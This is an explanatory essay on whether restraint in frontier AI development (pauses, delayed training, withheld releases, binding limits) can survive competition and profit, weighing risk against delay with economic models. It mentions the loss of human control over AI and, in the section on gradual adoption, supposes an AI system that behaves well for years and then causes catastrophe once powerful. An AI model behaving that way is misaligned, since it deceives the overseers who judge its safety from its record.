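# Can the moral case for restraint in AI survive profit, competition and the wish for both safety and progress?

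## What does restraint in AI mean, and what would its survival require?

Restraint in artificial intelligence (AI) means choosing to build, release or use less of the technology than one could, or to do so later, to lower the risk to other people. The debate mostly concerns general-purpose AI, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Within that field, it concerns the most capable current models, known as frontier models, and the companies that build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and xAI. The risks range from fraud and cyberattacks that people commit with AI's help to the loss of human control over AI systems.

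The basic moral case for restraint is that anyone who can lower a grave risk to others without sacrificing too much ought to do so. Few people in the industry reject this principle. The dispute is over whether it can guide companies that earn billions by moving fast, lose customers to rivals when they slow down, and sell something many people want.

Restraint in AI usually means something well short of a halt. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "pacing", the existing idea of slowing development so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a halt as both infeasible and undesirable but still asks for a slower pace. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, take a similar position in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people,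 but also think it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

### Five forms of restraint

The mildest form of restraint is to put more money and skilled staff into safety. In late 2026 Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to security, monitoring and related work, and began to move more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Customers may not notice the change, though moving engineers off capability work presumably slows that work a little.

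A company can also delay training. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. By delaying it, the company gives up time, but the more capable model does not yet exist for anyone to misuse, steal or lose control of.

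Withholding a release is different because the model already exists. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post by a critic of Anthropic, reports that the company kept a model named Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and that Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company a good part of a lead of several months. Withholding protects the public from outsiders who would misuse a model. It does less about dangers inside the company, where staff can keep using the model, perhaps to build the next one.

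A company can show restraint by selling its model but refusing some uses of it. Anthropic would not give the US government permission for every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic lost a powerful customer, but its refusal did not change the pace of development.

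Finally, a company can accept a limit that it cannot later abandon. Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on more capable successors, but it can drop this rule whenever it likes. Amodei has also asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, which would be binding. No such limit on speed exists yet.

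### What caution costs, and who pays

Caution can mean giving up revenue, time or a lead over rivals for the sake of safety, and it can delay benefits to people. AI companies can lose a lot by waiting because their products age so quickly. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its stock market listing came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A company in that position could not skip half a year of releases and expect its sales to hold up. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints.

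Much of the financial cost of restraint falls on people outside the leading AI companies. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the week after the heads of those companies called for a slowdown. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* estimates that such shares had produced nearly three quarters of the year's gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. Anyone with savings in an index fund therefore has a stake in the pace of AI. A slowdown may also hurt smaller AI firms. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' fear that it would entrench the largest developers just as others were trying to catch up.

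Restraint could also harm sick people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as he hopes, some people will die because of a delay, though nobody will be able to identify them.

But caution sometimes saves money. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27 percent of that went on running models for paying use; the rest included training, research and free users. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) infers that a slower pace could improve profits. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning the training delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise proves little about the delay. A delay that pays for itself is poor evidence that a moral argument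 has changed a company's conduct.

### Three pizza shops

A few terms from economics recur in this debate, and the example of a town with three pizza shops can explain them. All three shops deliver by car. A driver who speeds arrives sooner but endangers the children who live along the road.

That risk is an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. The shop owner sets the pace, while the families on the road bear the danger and get none of the revenue. Insurance and lawsuits make the owner pay for part of the harm, so he has some selfish reason to care. With frontier AI, that incentive may be weakest for the worst harms. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

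The shops are also in a race, a contest that rewards whoever arrives first, because hungry people order from the fastest shop. If one owner tells his drivers to slow down while the other two shops carry on, that is unilateral restraint. Some invented figures show the problem with it. If all three shops slowed down, the families would gain safety worth £90 a day and the customers would lose £30 a day in colder pizza, so the town would be £60 a day better off. No shop would lose orders to another. If one shop slows down alone, it loses £50 a day in profit to its rivals. The families gain only £10 a day, far less than a third of the £90, because most of the lost orders now travel in the other shops' fast cars.

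Anthropic has reasoned about itself in much the same way. In a policy document quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". When a pizza shop stops taking orders, other shops pick up nearly all of them, but it is much less obvious that when an AI company pauses for a month, its rivals make all the dangerous progress it gave up.

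Suppose next that two of the shops slow down, and the road becomes calm enough for the families to drop their petition against deliveries. The third shop keeps speeding. It can still deliver because the others slowed down, and it also picks up the impatient customers. Its owner is a free rider, someone who benefits from others' restraint without restraining himself. AI companies can do the same with safety research. Amodei hopes rivals will adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. A rival that does so saves the cost of the research and can spend the money on moving faster.

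A speed limit enforced by cameras would be a common rule, one that binds every competitor at once. No owner would lose orders by driving safely, since nobody may drive faster. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier*, describes a similar rule in motor racing, where a yellow flag obliges all drivers to slow down and forbids overtaking. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that OpenAI wants common standards partly so that developers who put safety first do not fall behind. But a common rule removes only the competitive disadvantage of driving slowly, and the pizza still arrives colder. The rule can also affect competitors unevenly. If the town requires an expensive speed recorder in every car, the chain will buy them and the family shop may close.

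### The position in December 2026

A few companies build frontier AI, and they are close together. Amodei estimates that the American ones are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. OpenAI expects revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, according to a press report relayed by Világgazdaság. Amodei of Anthropic, Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all asked for a slowdown within days of one another in September, and on 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published proposals for limits. But new models kept coming out, including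 OpenAI's Astra 6.2 and Google's Gemini Neon, both of which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. No binding limit on speed exists. Bengio and colleagues found in February that most risk management in the industry was voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports.

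### Four tests of survival

Whether the moral case for restraint can "survive" in these conditions is really four questions, and they may have different answers.

The argument passes the test of costs if it still holds once the costs are counted. In the town, the comparison is £90 against £30, and the argument passes. If the pizza cars also carried insulin for the pharmacy, the customers' side of the sum would grow and the argument might fail. Nobody has such clear figures for AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the danger. He is well placed to judge this, but he also runs an AI company.

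The test of decision is whether the argument changes what executives, directors, large shareholders and officials do. Agreeing with it in an essay is not enough, and neither is a pause they would have made anyway to save money. The people who decide can be very few. At Anthropic, a company that belongs to the co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The law under which Anthropic is incorporated also requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A moral argument therefore has room to work. But financial interest pulls strongly the other way, because the value of such a company depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own makers call dangerous, a tension that CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages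 of risks* highlights.

To survive, restraint would have to last even when rivals do not follow. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its models' abilities far outran safety research, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company could make this change without anyone there ceasing to believe in caution. By June, Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause* reports, Anthropic was writing that a worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing, but that one company slowing alone would only let its rivals pull away. The training delay in November, which Anthropic undertook alone, is some evidence that a company can hold back without its rivals, but it lasted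 only six weeks.

Restraint passes the test of spread only if it comes to bind everyone. A company can pass the test of rivals for years without coming near this, just as one careful pizza shop with loyal customers may stay in business for decades on a road that remains nearly as dangerous as before. Amodei puts some faith in example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company which stays at the front to set an example also draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, so haste spreads along with the good habits. Amodei himself holds that only law can secure compliance across the industry.

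An argument can pass the test of costs and fail all the others because that test adds up everyone's gains and losses, and no one decides on everyone's behalf. Each shop owner can agree that the town would be £60 a day better off and still expect to lose £50 himself if he slows down first. If his conscience makes him do it anyway, he may go bankrupt or sell to someone with less conscience. Even if he stays in business, the other two are still speeding. All this can happen without anyone reasoning badly or being especially wicked. So a company that drops a safety pledge under pressure has not shown that the pledge was wrong. Nor does the adoption of a rule show that the argument for it was right, since the pizza chain might campaign for speed recorders because it wants the family shop to close.

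## What is the moral case for restraint, and what does delay cost?

The moral case for restraint can take the form of a short argument:

1. Anyone who imposes a risk of grave and irreversible harm on people who have not agreed to it needs a strong justification (the consent premise).
2. Frontier AI, at its present pace, imposes such a risk (the danger premise).
3. Slower development would lower that risk, and would do less harm than it prevents (the delay premise).
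4. So those who can slow development down ought to do so.

Few people dispute the consent premise in its general form. The delay premise is the most contested, because some people may die of diseases that faster development would have cured in time.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

Suppose a chemical company wants to build a plant beside a village. The plant would make a medicine cheaper, but it has a one in fifty chance of exploding and killing everyone there. Most people would think the company may not simply go ahead, even if the medicine would save more lives on average than the explosion would take. The company might be entitled to build if the villagers themselves needed the medicine, no safer site existed, and someone outside the company had checked the figures. The consent premise can't require everyone's actual agreement, though, because drivers and airlines impose small risks on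 strangers every day and couldn't ask them all.

The philosopher Hans Jonas defended a stricter rule in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. He argued that older ethics dealt with how people treat those near them, whereas modern technology can alter the conditions of life for everyone who will ever live. He concluded that a forecast of disaster deserves more weight than a forecast of bliss, and that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence. He left some room for desperate gambles to avert a terrible evil, but none for gambles to make a tolerable life splendid.

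Whether Jonas's rule forbids fast AI development depends on how bad we think ageing and disease are. The rule forbids a company from risking extinction to improve a life that is already tolerable, but it might allow the risk if ageing and disease are themselves the terrible evil to be escaped. Jonas would presumably still have objected, because he cared most about the survival of humanity, which ordinary deaths do not threaten, though that may not persuade someone dying of cancer at forty.

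The precautionary principle is milder. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. By that standard, the lack of proof that AI is dangerous does not justify doing nothing about it. But the principle does not settle how much to do, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires knowing what it costs and achieves.

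A stricter version, which forbids using a technology until its makers have proved it safe, is harder to defend because refusing a technology can also kill people. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, mentions that the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccines might have failed, but a rule that counts only the risks of acting would ignore those deaths.

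Some people see no moral difference between killing someone and failing to save them. For them, the consent premise requires only that the benefits exceed the harms. Most people do see a difference, which gives them a reason to want the benefits to exceed the harms by a clear margin before anyone exposes strangers to danger.

### How dangerous is the present pace?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI, roughly the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10 percent. The survey came out in 2024, before the current models existed.

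Views at the extremes are far apart. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard superintelligence as almost certain doom, while other people think the worry is silly. None of these estimates is based on a record like the millions of flights used to calculate an aircraft's crash rate.

The disagreement alone does not refute the danger premise. If half the engineers who inspected a bridge gave it at least a 5 percent chance of collapse, few people would drive across it just because the other half were less worried. Bridge engineers have a record of successful predictions, however, and AI researchers have none about extinction. The researchers' answers are a good reason to take the risk seriously, but they are not reliable enough for precise calculations.

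Amodei thinks the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed. If he is right, the number that matters for restraint is how much a slower pace would reduce the risk, which the researchers' estimates of total risk do not measure. Someone who puts the total at 3 percent but thinks a slower pace would remove most of it has a safety reason to want a slowdown, while someone who puts it at 20 percent and thinks pace makes no difference does not.

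### Does waiting make AI safer?

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the basic reason for restraint. At each stage of development, people need enough time to make sure that the AI systems they build next will not destroy humanity. AI systems may come to do most of this safety research, and much faster than people, but how long they have will still matter.

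Grace thinks slowing down is probably worth trying, but she collects the objections she has heard. Some people think a slowdown would only postpone the disaster by a few years. Others think faster progress is smoother, with fewer sudden jumps. Still others expect safety work to achieve little until the dangerous system is nearly built, so they think researchers should get close to it quickly and then stop.

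This last objection has some force, since nobody can test safety measures on a system that does not exist. Bostrom accepts it, and expects very rapid safety progress in the first weeks or months after a sufficiently capable system becomes available, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then a long slowdown as researchers run out of tractable problems. But if he is right, waiting does reduce risk, provided that it happens once such a system is available.

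Bostrom also describes how waiting could increase the risk. If developers stop training large models while chips and algorithms keep improving, they may be able to build something far more powerful as soon as the pause ends. Society would then face a sudden leap without first getting used to smaller steps.

The delay premise, that slower AI development lowers the risk, is plausible if people use the time for safety work and if the other ingredients of more powerful AI do not accumulate meanwhile. If those ingredients do accumulate, delay may even increase the risk. Nobody has measured how much a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe, and much of the rest of the argument depends on that number.

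### The people who would die waiting

Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he thinks superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between an operation that may be fatal and certain death without it.

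The comparison with heart surgery is a good answer to anyone who treats the present as safe. But a heart patient chooses the risk for himself, and nobody else dies if the operation fails. The surgeon doesn't usually profit from operating sooner. Even a patient who badly needs surgery may sensibly wait a month for a better surgeon.

Delay would also prolong poverty. Suppose AI could raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent. If the faster growth begins a year late, incomes in every later year are about 7 percent lower than without the delay. A software engineer in California would hardly notice the difference, but a family that struggles to buy food would notice it if the growth reached them. Jones observes that people with little to spend gain most from extra consumption and should therefore be more willing to gamble for it. Bostrom adds that the old and the sick also have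 more reason to gamble, because they cannot wait for better odds. If the interests of the worst off deserve extra weight, as many moral philosophers believe, that is a reason to move faster.

Some advocates of accelerating AI base their case entirely on people now alive. They argue that the medical benefits to these people are fairly easy to foresee, whereas nobody can know how a delay today would affect people millions of years from now. They think it would be wrong to let billions of living people suffer for the sake of such speculation. This is a strong reply to anyone who defends restraint only on behalf of distant generations, but it is weaker against the fear of extinction, because extinction would kill the same people the advocates want to save.

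Caution can also help less careful developers build powerful AI first. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it before democracies do. Suppose a careful developer would run a 5 percent risk of catastrophe and a careless one 15 percent, and the careless one has a 20 percent chance of being first. The overall risk is 7 percent. If the careful developer slows down and the careless one's chance of being first rises to 40 percent, the overall risk becomes 9 percent. To keep the overall risk at 7 percent, the delay would have to reduce the careful developer's risk to about 1.7 percent. This added risk comes from slowing down alone, and it disappears if a common rule binds both developers. Whether "someone else would build it anyway" can excuse building it is a separate question.

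### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose that advanced AI would end all deaths from the day it arrived, and that its makers could release it now or in a year. About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Waiting a year therefore costs 60 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay pays if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 60 million divided by 8 billion, or 0.75 percentage points. If it brings the risk down from 10 percent to 9, for instance, it saves 80 million lives on average and costs 60 million. (The true threshold is slightly lower, because some of the 60 million would have died in the catastrophe anyway.)

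The population figures hold up. Bostrom's 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, and the world has a little over 8.2 billion people, which again gives about 0.75 percent. The optimistic assumption about AI matters far more than the rounding, as do the choices about what to count:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would end all deaths | 0.75 points |
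| AI would prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths | 0.08 points |
| AI would give those 60 million people ten more years each, and extinction would cost everyone 40 years | 0.19 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and one future person counts for each living person | 0.38 points |
| AI would end all deaths, and a trillion future people count | 0.006 points |

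Counting years of life makes delay look less harmful if AI brings only modest medical progress, because many of the people who die in any given year are old. But if AI could cure ageing, an 80-year-old would have as many years to gain as a 20-year-old, and the threshold would return to 0.75 points. Bostrom also thinks it far from certain that a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. If it killed half of humanity, a year's delay would have to lower the risk by 1.5 points.

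The threshold also shows how the danger premise and the delay premise depend on each other. If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which justifies the delay even on the most optimistic view of AI's benefits. If the risk is 5 percent, the same work lowers it by only half a point, which is too little to justify the delay on that view. Anyone who puts the total risk below 0.75 percent and believes that AI would end all deaths should oppose a year's delay even if it made AI perfectly safe. A worldwide delay of six weeks is much easier to justify because the reduction it requires is less than 0.1 points.

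If we count a trillion future people, almost any reduction in risk justifies a year's delay. Shulman and Thornley think this reasoning goes too far, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people now alive. They argue that democratic governments can't base policy on that, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

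The people who decide when to deploy AI may not consider future generations at all. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he found that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk. An ageing executive who thinks only of himself could therefore be in more of a hurry than humanity should be, even without a profit motive.

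### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then pausing

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Even with a 97 percent chance of killing everybody, a launch would give people an average of 42 more years, so by this measure it would be worth the risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

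The 97 percent figure has little bearing on restraint, since hardly anyone has to choose between superintelligence today and no superintelligence ever. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety work steadily lowers the risk. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, he calculates a best delay of about eight months. If the risk halves each year, the best delay is 2.6 years, because waiting lowers the risk more. If the risk does not fall at all, it is best to launch at once. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years.

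Some of these waits are short because Bostrom simplifies by giving everyone the same 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which yields an average of 40 remaining years. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the number implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. The real rate is lower because many people are young and will probably live for decades. If we use 0.75 percent in his formula instead, the eight-month wait becomes about eleven years. With his other assumptions unchanged, the correct wait is probably a little shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years rather than months. If the risk starts at 5 percent and falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is still best.

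The calculation also treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. When he allows for this reluctance, the best delays get longer, but not dramatically.

Bostrom's advice is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a sufficiently capable system, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully, because safety work achieves most at that stage. This would place nearly all the restraint when holding back is hardest, because the leading company would have an enormously valuable product ready to sell and, by his account, a lead of only a few months. He does not recommend a particular policy, because a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

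The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic predicted that people would quote its surgery comparison in favour of acceleration generally, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. A reply defended the calculation as one component of a more complex moral view. That seems fair, because it shows that the interests of living people can favour a fairly early launch, but it leaves out future generations by design and does not cover who is entitled to take the gamble.

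### How much risk is a richer world worth?

Much of what people hope to get from AI, such as higher incomes and cheaper goods, is less dramatic than a 1,400-year life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a working paper that became a journal article in 2024), Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk such gains could justify.

In his simpler model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society has to choose how long to use it. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is 1 percent of six, or 0.06 years of consumption, while the gain from growth is 0.10, so society should continue. But as people get richer, they will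 give up more consumption for an extra year of life. Once that year is worth ten years of consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and society should stop.

How soon this happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, society should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction.

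The results differ so much because wellbeing has a ceiling when extra wealth loses its value faster, and the average American is already close to it. In Jones's model, infinite wealth would make her only a sixth better off. She already has a warm house and enough to eat, and little else she could buy would be worth risking her life for. The size of the risk matters just as much. If each year of AI carries a 2 percent chance of extinction, the expected loss is 0.12 and the gain is still only 0.10, so society should not use AI at all.

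Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live to 100 on average. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept in exchange for various benefits:

| Value of each doubling of consumption, compared with the one before | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 percent growth and lives of 200 years |
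|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If extra consumption loses value quickly, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer lives can justify a much larger one, because extinction takes away years of life and medicine adds them, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone who expects to live 100 more years and values every year equally would accept up to a 50 percent chance of losing them all in order to have 200. Jones's figures are lower mainly because people in his model care less about distant years.

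The loss from delay therefore depends much more on whether AI improves medicine than on whether it makes people richer. If AI mainly makes goods cheaper, rich societies, at least, should accept very little risk for it. If it doubles lifespans, they may reasonably accept much more. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, also finds that the case for taking high risks weakens once the model allows for economic growth without advanced AI, because people who can get richer anyway have less reason to gamble.

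Jones, however, compares AI with never having AI. He points out that it may be best to wait until safety work can reduce the risk no further, and his limits apply only then. Taking a 29 percent risk may be better than never having AI, but it could still be foolish if ten years of work would bring the risk down to 5 percent. The same problem affects his most surprising result. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI extends lives, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because later generations would live longer too. But most of those generations would get the longer lives even if AI arrived a few decades later.

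Jones's model also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each individual faces the same danger. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

### What safety is worth in money

In his later paper, Jones assumes that somebody will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its annual output, mostly by restricting economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those it threatened. American officials value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the average American produces in a year.

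Society should not necessarily spend so much, because the money may not buy much safety. Jones assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over the next ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that removing a quarter of it would take a whole year's output. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

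Since nobody knows the true figures, he repeats the calculation ten million times with different values. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output, but in a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. In these runs he gives no weight to future generations. When he counts as many future people as are alive now, the average rises to 18.4 percent.

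Jones accepts a 4.9 percent risk of extinction in one paper and supports spending heavily to reduce a 1 percent risk in another. These positions are consistent, just as a patient can reasonably agree to a dangerous operation and also pay a great deal for a better surgeon. His figures are evidence that restraint could be worth a high cost. If people should be willing to give up several percent of output for safety, they should also accept a slowdown that costs the same and reduces risk as much. The weak point is again the uncertainty about how much the effort would reduce risk. Jones assumes his figures for how well spending works, and the results depend heavily on them. In some runs, the best amount to spend is zero.

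### Going slowly enough to learn

Jones's models leave out most of what people could learn over time. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman make learning central in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology spreads through the economy one sector at a time. Adopting it makes a sector more productive, but the technology may turn out to be very harmful, and a sector that depends on it cannot easily give it up. According to Jones's summary, such irreversible harm can make it best to delay adoption.

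Waiting helps society learn whether a technology is safe, because each year without disaster gives people more reason to believe it is. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster later. They also find that a more promising technology can deserve slower adoption if its potential harm grows with its productivity. A hospital might let AI schedule appointments long before it lets AI prescribe drugs, because a wrong prescription does more damage than a missed appointment. The hospital would have more reason for such care if the AI were more powerful.

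This gives people who are unsure about the danger a reason to go slowly. It works best when small failures come before large ones. If an AI system could behave well for years and then cause a catastrophe once it had enough power, people would wrongly conclude from those years that it was safe. Gradual adoption also limits how companies use AI, but some of the gravest risks arise inside the companies building it.

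Carlsmith thinks humanity should at least give itself the option of slowing down if the evidence of danger grows, which he calls "building the brakes". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at half a percent may oppose a year's delay today and still want the ability to slow down later, because next year's evidence could raise their estimate to 10 percent. But Carlsmith fears an international system able to restrain AI would concentrate power, and Bostrom fears a pause people accept because they expect it to be brief might never end.

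## Can a society have both safety and progress?

Any calculation of how long to delay AI assumes that extra safety costs some progress. Politicians, executives and voters often reject this assumption and say that we can have both. They may mean any of four things:

1. Safety makes the product better, so pursuing one brings the other (the quality claim).
2. Companies are wasteful at present, so they could achieve more of both (the waste claim).
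3. Going slower now leads to more progress later (the patience claim).
4. Safety never costs any progress (the no-price claim).

The quality, waste and patience claims are each true in some cases. The no-price claim is almost certainly false, but people often treat an example of one of these three more modest claims as proof of it.

The claim that safety makes a product better holds much more for dangers to the customer than for dangers to other people. A business that uses AI for its accounts benefits from a system that doesn't invent invoices, but it gains nothing when the system refuses to help a stranger make a weapon.

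According to the patience claim, caution leads to more progress in the long run but less at first. Suppose a pizza driver hits a child and the town bans deliveries. Had the shop delivered more slowly, it would have sold fewer pizzas in the first year but more over ten years. The people who lose out early may not be the ones who gain later, since a patient who dies during an AI slowdown gets nothing from the faster progress that follows.

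### When safety is free

Suppose one of the pizza shops sends out cars with bald tyres, and its drivers often get lost. If the owner buys new tyres and a map, the shop delivers more pizzas and has fewer near misses. After that, the only way to reduce near misses further is to drive more slowly.

| The shop's choice | Pizzas an hour | Near misses a month |
|---|---|---|
| Bald tyres, no map | 40 | 6 |
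| New tyres, map, fast driving | 44 | 4 |
| New tyres, map, moderate driving | 42 | 2 |
| New tyres, map, slow driving | 34 | 1 |

Economists call the best available combinations a frontier. The shop with bald tyres is inside the frontier, so it can become safer without giving up any pizzas, though new tyres cost money. The other three combinations are on the frontier, where more safety means fewer pizzas. The number of pizzas lost for each near miss avoided also rises as driving slows. Moderate driving avoids two near misses and loses two pizzas an hour, while slow driving avoids one more near miss and loses another eight pizzas.

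Automatic brakes would move the frontier outwards. The shop's drivers could then drive fast and have only one near miss a month. But the owner might tell them to go faster still and deliver 50 pizzas an hour, which would bring back the four near misses a month. AI companies face the same temptation, because a better safety technique lets them release a more powerful model at the same level of risk.

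Amodei has proposed an international speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves, and he argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage and might make everyone much safer, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the pizza shop, this is the step from fast to moderate driving. He may be right, but he offers no measurements to support his judgement, and he assumes that rival countries would slow down too.

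### What the public wants

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from late September 2026, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a February survey that also let people answer "not sure", in which 63 percent said too quickly and 2 percent too slowly.

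The public wants progress as well as safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a September survey of 2,051 adults, shows the wish for both most clearly. Americans wanted to slow AI down, but hardly any wanted to stop it, and most thought the country must develop it faster than China.

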